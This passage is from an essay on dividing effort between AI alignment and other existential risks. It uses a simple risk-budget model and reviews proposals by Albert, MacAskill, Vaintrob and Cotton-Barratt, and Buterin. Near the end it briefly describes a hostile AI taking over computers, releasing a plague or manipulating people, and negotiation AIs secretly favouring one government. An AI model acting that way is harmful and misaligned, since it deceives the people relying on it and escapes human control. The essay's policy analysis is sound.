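| 7.1 | 2.9 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.8% | 4% | 5.8% |

If all ten units of effort go to alignment, the tenth removes only about 0.3 percentage points of risk. It would have removed 1.2 points if spent on the other risks. An even split also leaves more risk than the best split, but the excess is much smaller than under full concentration.

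The best split depends little on how hard alignment is. If halving the AI risk took two units of effort instead of four, alignment should get 6.3 units, and if it took eight, alignment should get 6.9. When alignment is easier, each unit achieves more, but people also need fewer units to make the remaining AI risk small.

### When alignment should get everything

Alignment should get all ten units if the other risks are small enough. With everything else in the example unchanged, they would have to total less than about 0.9% instead of 4%. Some people think pandemics and nuclear war pose little direct existential risk, because they could kill billions of people but would almost certainly leave enough survivors to rebuild. Even if that is right, these disasters could add to the risk indirectly, since a world recovering from a nuclear war might build AI less carefully.

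Putting all effort into alignment is also best if the other risks are hard enough to reduce, taking about nine units of effort to halve instead of two. But if each halving takes more effort than the last, as logarithmic returns imply, the case for splitting effort is stronger, because the first units of effort on a neglected problem are especially valuable.

The size of the budget may matter more than how it is divided. A budget of twenty units, divided in the best way, would reduce the total risk to 1.4%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model to estimate how much a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay to avoid existential risk from AI. The planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year, while actual spending on AI safety is close to 0%. The 10% figure holds even for risk estimates as low as those of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for his scepticism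 about such dangers.

People may be willing to pay more than a field could usefully spend, though. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on other world problems. They could not supervise the spending of a tenth of the world economy. But so few people do this work that alignment could grow a great deal without taking anyone away from preventing pandemics or wars.

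### Leaving other problems to AI

The boldest argument for concentrating on alignment is that AI will solve the other problems anyway. *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (Albert, 2025) asks why effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, should spend time and money on disease and pandemics now if an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent pandemics. Albert would rather see the money go to AI safety, particularly to automating alignment research.

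In the ten-unit example, this argument works if trustworthy AI would cut the other risks by more than about 78%, from 4% to less than 0.9%. But AI can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before AI arrives. If half of the 4% falls in the years before then and AI would eliminate the rest, alignment should get about 8.4 units and the other risks should still get 1.6.

The argument is therefore much stronger if AI is coming soon. At 0.1% a year, the other risks add up to 0.9% in about nine years. On these assumptions, putting everything into alignment is reasonable for someone who expects aligned superintelligence within five years, but not for someone who expects it in thirty.

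Even a short wait could be unusually dangerous, because AI may speed up biology before AI can protect people from the results. Nobody today knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. If AI compressed several decades of biological research into five years, somebody might learn how in that time, even if every AI system refused to help with weapons. Governments would also have less time to respond to each discovery. Assuming the same risk every year would then understate the danger of waiting.

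Some work also has to start early because it takes a long time. A superintelligent adviser might draft an excellent treaty in an afternoon, but legislatures would still have to ratify it and governments would have to train inspectors. Other opportunities disappear once it is clear who will develop superintelligence first. Two rival states with equal chances might both prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to a coin flip for all of them. They could agree to share while neither knows which will lead, but once one is clearly ahead, it has less reason to sign.

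Albert's argument is stronger for work that people could easily redo later. If AI will soon search for antiviral drugs a thousand times faster than chemists can, another year of searching by hand will add little to the eventual total. It would help only against an outbreak that came before the AI search began. The argument is weaker for mask stockpiles and better ventilation, because factories and builders need time to supply them, and both protect people in the meantime.

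The philosopher William MacAskill shares this expectation of rapid progress but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he argues that effective altruists should continue working on AI safety and biological risks while taking on more problems, including AI-driven persuasion, the concentration of human power and the welfare of AI systems. Alignment alone would not solve several of these, such as the concentration of power.

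### Speeding up the most useful AI tools

People could also use AI against other risks without waiting for a superintelligence. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up AI applications that would help people foresee dangers, cooperate or deal with specific threats. They think perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this now, and that the share could easily exceed half once these applications become important.

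The 30% would not all come out of alignment work, because one of the recommended applications is automated alignment research. The proposal is about how people work as well as which risk they work on. For example, a biologist could stay in biosecurity but spend her time collecting the data that a future AI system would need to recognise dangerous DNA.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to bring a useful tool forward by decades, because companies will build many of them anyway. Extra effort might gain only weeks or months for tools with obvious commercial value, but many months or even years for those with few paying customers. People could speed up a tool by assembling training data, creating tests that developers can use to measure progress, persuading companies to devote computing power to the work, or removing obstacles to adoption. None of this requires everyone's consent,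 whereas delaying a dangerous technology often does.

A few months could matter if they changed the order in which technologies arrived. Suppose a new method of designing viruses will become widely available in 24 months, and a screening system that can recognise the viruses will be ready in 27. If the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.5% a month while nobody can screen for them, the three-month gap adds about 1.5%. Finishing the screening system three months earlier would remove that risk, and finishing it even sooner would add nothing in this example.

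Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe what these tools could do, which is only weak evidence of how well they will work. But many of the tools would require less trust than a general adviser, because people could check their output or limit what they controlled.

### How much trust each tool needs

A forecasting tool could give governments early warning of a technology or a crisis. People can score its predictions once they know what happened, so its record on ordinary questions could give governments reason to trust it. Its accuracy on rare events is harder to check. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 separate crises a 1% chance of ending in war, but the true chance is 3%. There is about a one-in-five chance that at most one of them will end in war, which would make the tool look accurate. Governments would therefore have to trust that a tool that predicts common events well also predicts wars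 well.

Negotiation tools could find agreements that diplomats miss. Suppose two governments are discussing a limit on missiles. One would accept any limit of at least 300, and the other any limit of at most 400, but neither wants to reveal its figure because the other would then insist on it. If both told an AI system in confidence, it could propose 350 and disclose nothing else. Each government could judge the proposal for itself, so it would not have to trust the system's views on foreign policy, but it would have to trust the system to keep secrets and be impartial. A system that favoured the first government could propose 395, and the second might accept without realising that it could have got a lower limit.

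Treaty verification requires more trust. An AI inspector could examine a secret weapons site and report only whether the country was complying. That country would need to know that the inspector could not leak anything else, and its rival that the inspector would not miss a violation. Each would worry that the other had tampered with it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust systems might even enforce parts of a treaty. That would require far more trust, because governments can investigate a mistaken report but may be unable to undo a wrongful punishment.

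Pathogen monitoring probably needs the least alignment work. AI systems could screen orders for synthetic DNA and look for signs of a new disease in hospital records or sewage. Testers can place fake orders for dangerous sequences to see whether the system catches them, and a laboratory can check each alarm. The main danger is that the system misses a pathogen unlike any in the tests. Even then, people would be no worse off than before, provided health agencies had kept their own epidemiologists.

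Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that tools for cooperation could also help a small group take power and keep it. They are particularly concerned about tools that let people bind themselves to a promise, because these could make an extortionist's threat credible as well as a disarmament treaty. A developer of negotiation software therefore has to consider who will use it, even if the software never deceives anyone.

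### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommends spreading effort over many kinds of protection. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls for faster development of technologies that make defence easier than attack and do not give more power to central authorities. The "d" stands for several words, including "defensive" and "decentralized". He means defences against biological, physical and computer attacks, and against manipulation.

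He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks. When a third virus spreads, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it, and hospitals everywhere can soon make a vaccine from public instructions. Filters clean the air in most buildings. Only about 60% of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home when they are infected, but with the filters that is enough for each case to cause fewer than one new case on average. The pandemic disappears within two months without anyone having to trust a single adviser.

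Buterin prefers decentralised defences partly because central authorities may cause the danger themselves. He argues that government-funded research may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, a claim that is still disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. An air filter works even if the authorities are wrong. But some protections do need a central authority, such as screening DNA orders, because if even one supplier in a hundred refuses to screen, a terrorist can use that supplier.

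The objection that Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect AGI within three years and superintelligence three years later. They argued that this leaves too little time to build defences, so governments must also slow down dangerous AI. Buterin agreed that defence alone might not be enough. One of two measures he considered was legal liability for the harm AI causes. He suggested that liability might even extend to the owners of computers that a rogue AI takes over, which would give them a strong reason to improve their security.

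If liability were too weak, Buterin would support the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips could contain a component that stopped them unless three international bodies all approved their continued use every week. The bodies could not approve one machine without approving all the others, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army. He regards both liability and the chip control as temporary measures, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do today.

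The defences would also be useful against AI. Buterin points out that an AI system trying to take over the world might hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people. Better software security, disease control and ways of checking information would make each of these harder. Work on "other risks" would then lower both terms in the budget example. If each unit of this work were also a quarter as effective against AI risk as a unit of alignment research, the best plan would give it about 3.8 units instead of 2.9, and the total risk would fall to 4.0%.

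That assumes ordinary defences would slow a hostile superintelligence down. They might stop a system that was only somewhat more capable than humans, or that was limited to tools people already understood. They would be much less useful against one that could invent a new kind of attack. People who expect AI to improve gradually therefore have more reason to favour Buterin's approach than people who expect a sudden jump.

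### Work that helps whenever AI arrives

Since nobody knows when superintelligence will come, McAleese recommends "robustly positive" actions, Bostrom's term for actions that are very likely to help in a wide range of circumstances. McAleese's list includes AI safety research, research on other existential risks, better international relations and studies of which strategies would reduce risk overall.

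Reducing other risks can also allow more time for alignment work. If better defences halved the background hazard, a 50-year delay in building superintelligence would carry about a 2% risk of catastrophe from other causes instead of 4%. People who think alignment is very hard therefore have an extra reason to want progress on preventing pandemics and war, provided that governments are willing to use the extra time.

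McAleese included AI safety research partly because it seemed unlikely to backfire, but Nielsen and Krueger fear that it could lead companies to release powerful systems sooner. Some alignment work may carry less of this risk, such as tests that reveal deception, which give a company a reason to hold a system back. Techniques that make a chatbot more pleasant mainly encourage the company to sell more.

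Insisting that every project do well whether AI arrives soon or late also has a drawback. If AI will arrive in three years, a study of alignment in today's language models may be worth more than a treaty that takes twenty years to negotiate. The treaty may be the better investment if AI is forty years away, since researchers may have abandoned today's designs long before then. Funders who followed this rule would reject both projects, even though supporting them together would be a sensible way to prepare.

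### What a single focus would do to the field

Sharing a single priority can make cooperation easier. Governments that will not negotiate about every dangerous technology might negotiate about one, and the public can remember one warning more easily than ten. Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI is especially urgent. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, part of the online material for their book, they observe that a significant fraction of the world's economy goes into making AI more capable, whereas investors are not spending tens of billions of dollars on superviruses. They still regard nuclear war and bioterrorism as real threats.

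People can share a purpose without all working on the same problem. Buterin reports that people from very different fields took a real interest in each other's work at a 2024 event on defensive technology. A broad aim such as making attacks harder may be enough to attract donors and volunteers. It would also lose less support than a campaign about AI alone if AI progress stalled and the public stopped worrying.

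Concentrating on alignment could also give a few AI developers too much influence. Alignment researchers often need access to the most powerful models, and only a handful of companies have them. If nearly all the money for reducing existential risk went to alignment, those companies would employ many of the experts, decide which outsiders could run experiments, and help define what counted as success. An expert who wanted to keep her access might hesitate to say a model was too dangerous to release. Public funding and a legal right of access for independent researchers would help, but somebody would have to arrange them before the companies became indispensable.

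Fields that lost funding might take a long time to recover. Suppose 1,000 specialists work on preventing biological attacks. If the field stopped recruiting and 8% of them left each year, only about 430 would remain after ten years. If funders then discovered that AI could not protect people from engineered viruses, they could restore the budget in a month, but a new virologist might need eight years of training. The remaining specialists would also have less time for research, because only they could teach. Recruiting even 40 people a year would have kept the field above 650.
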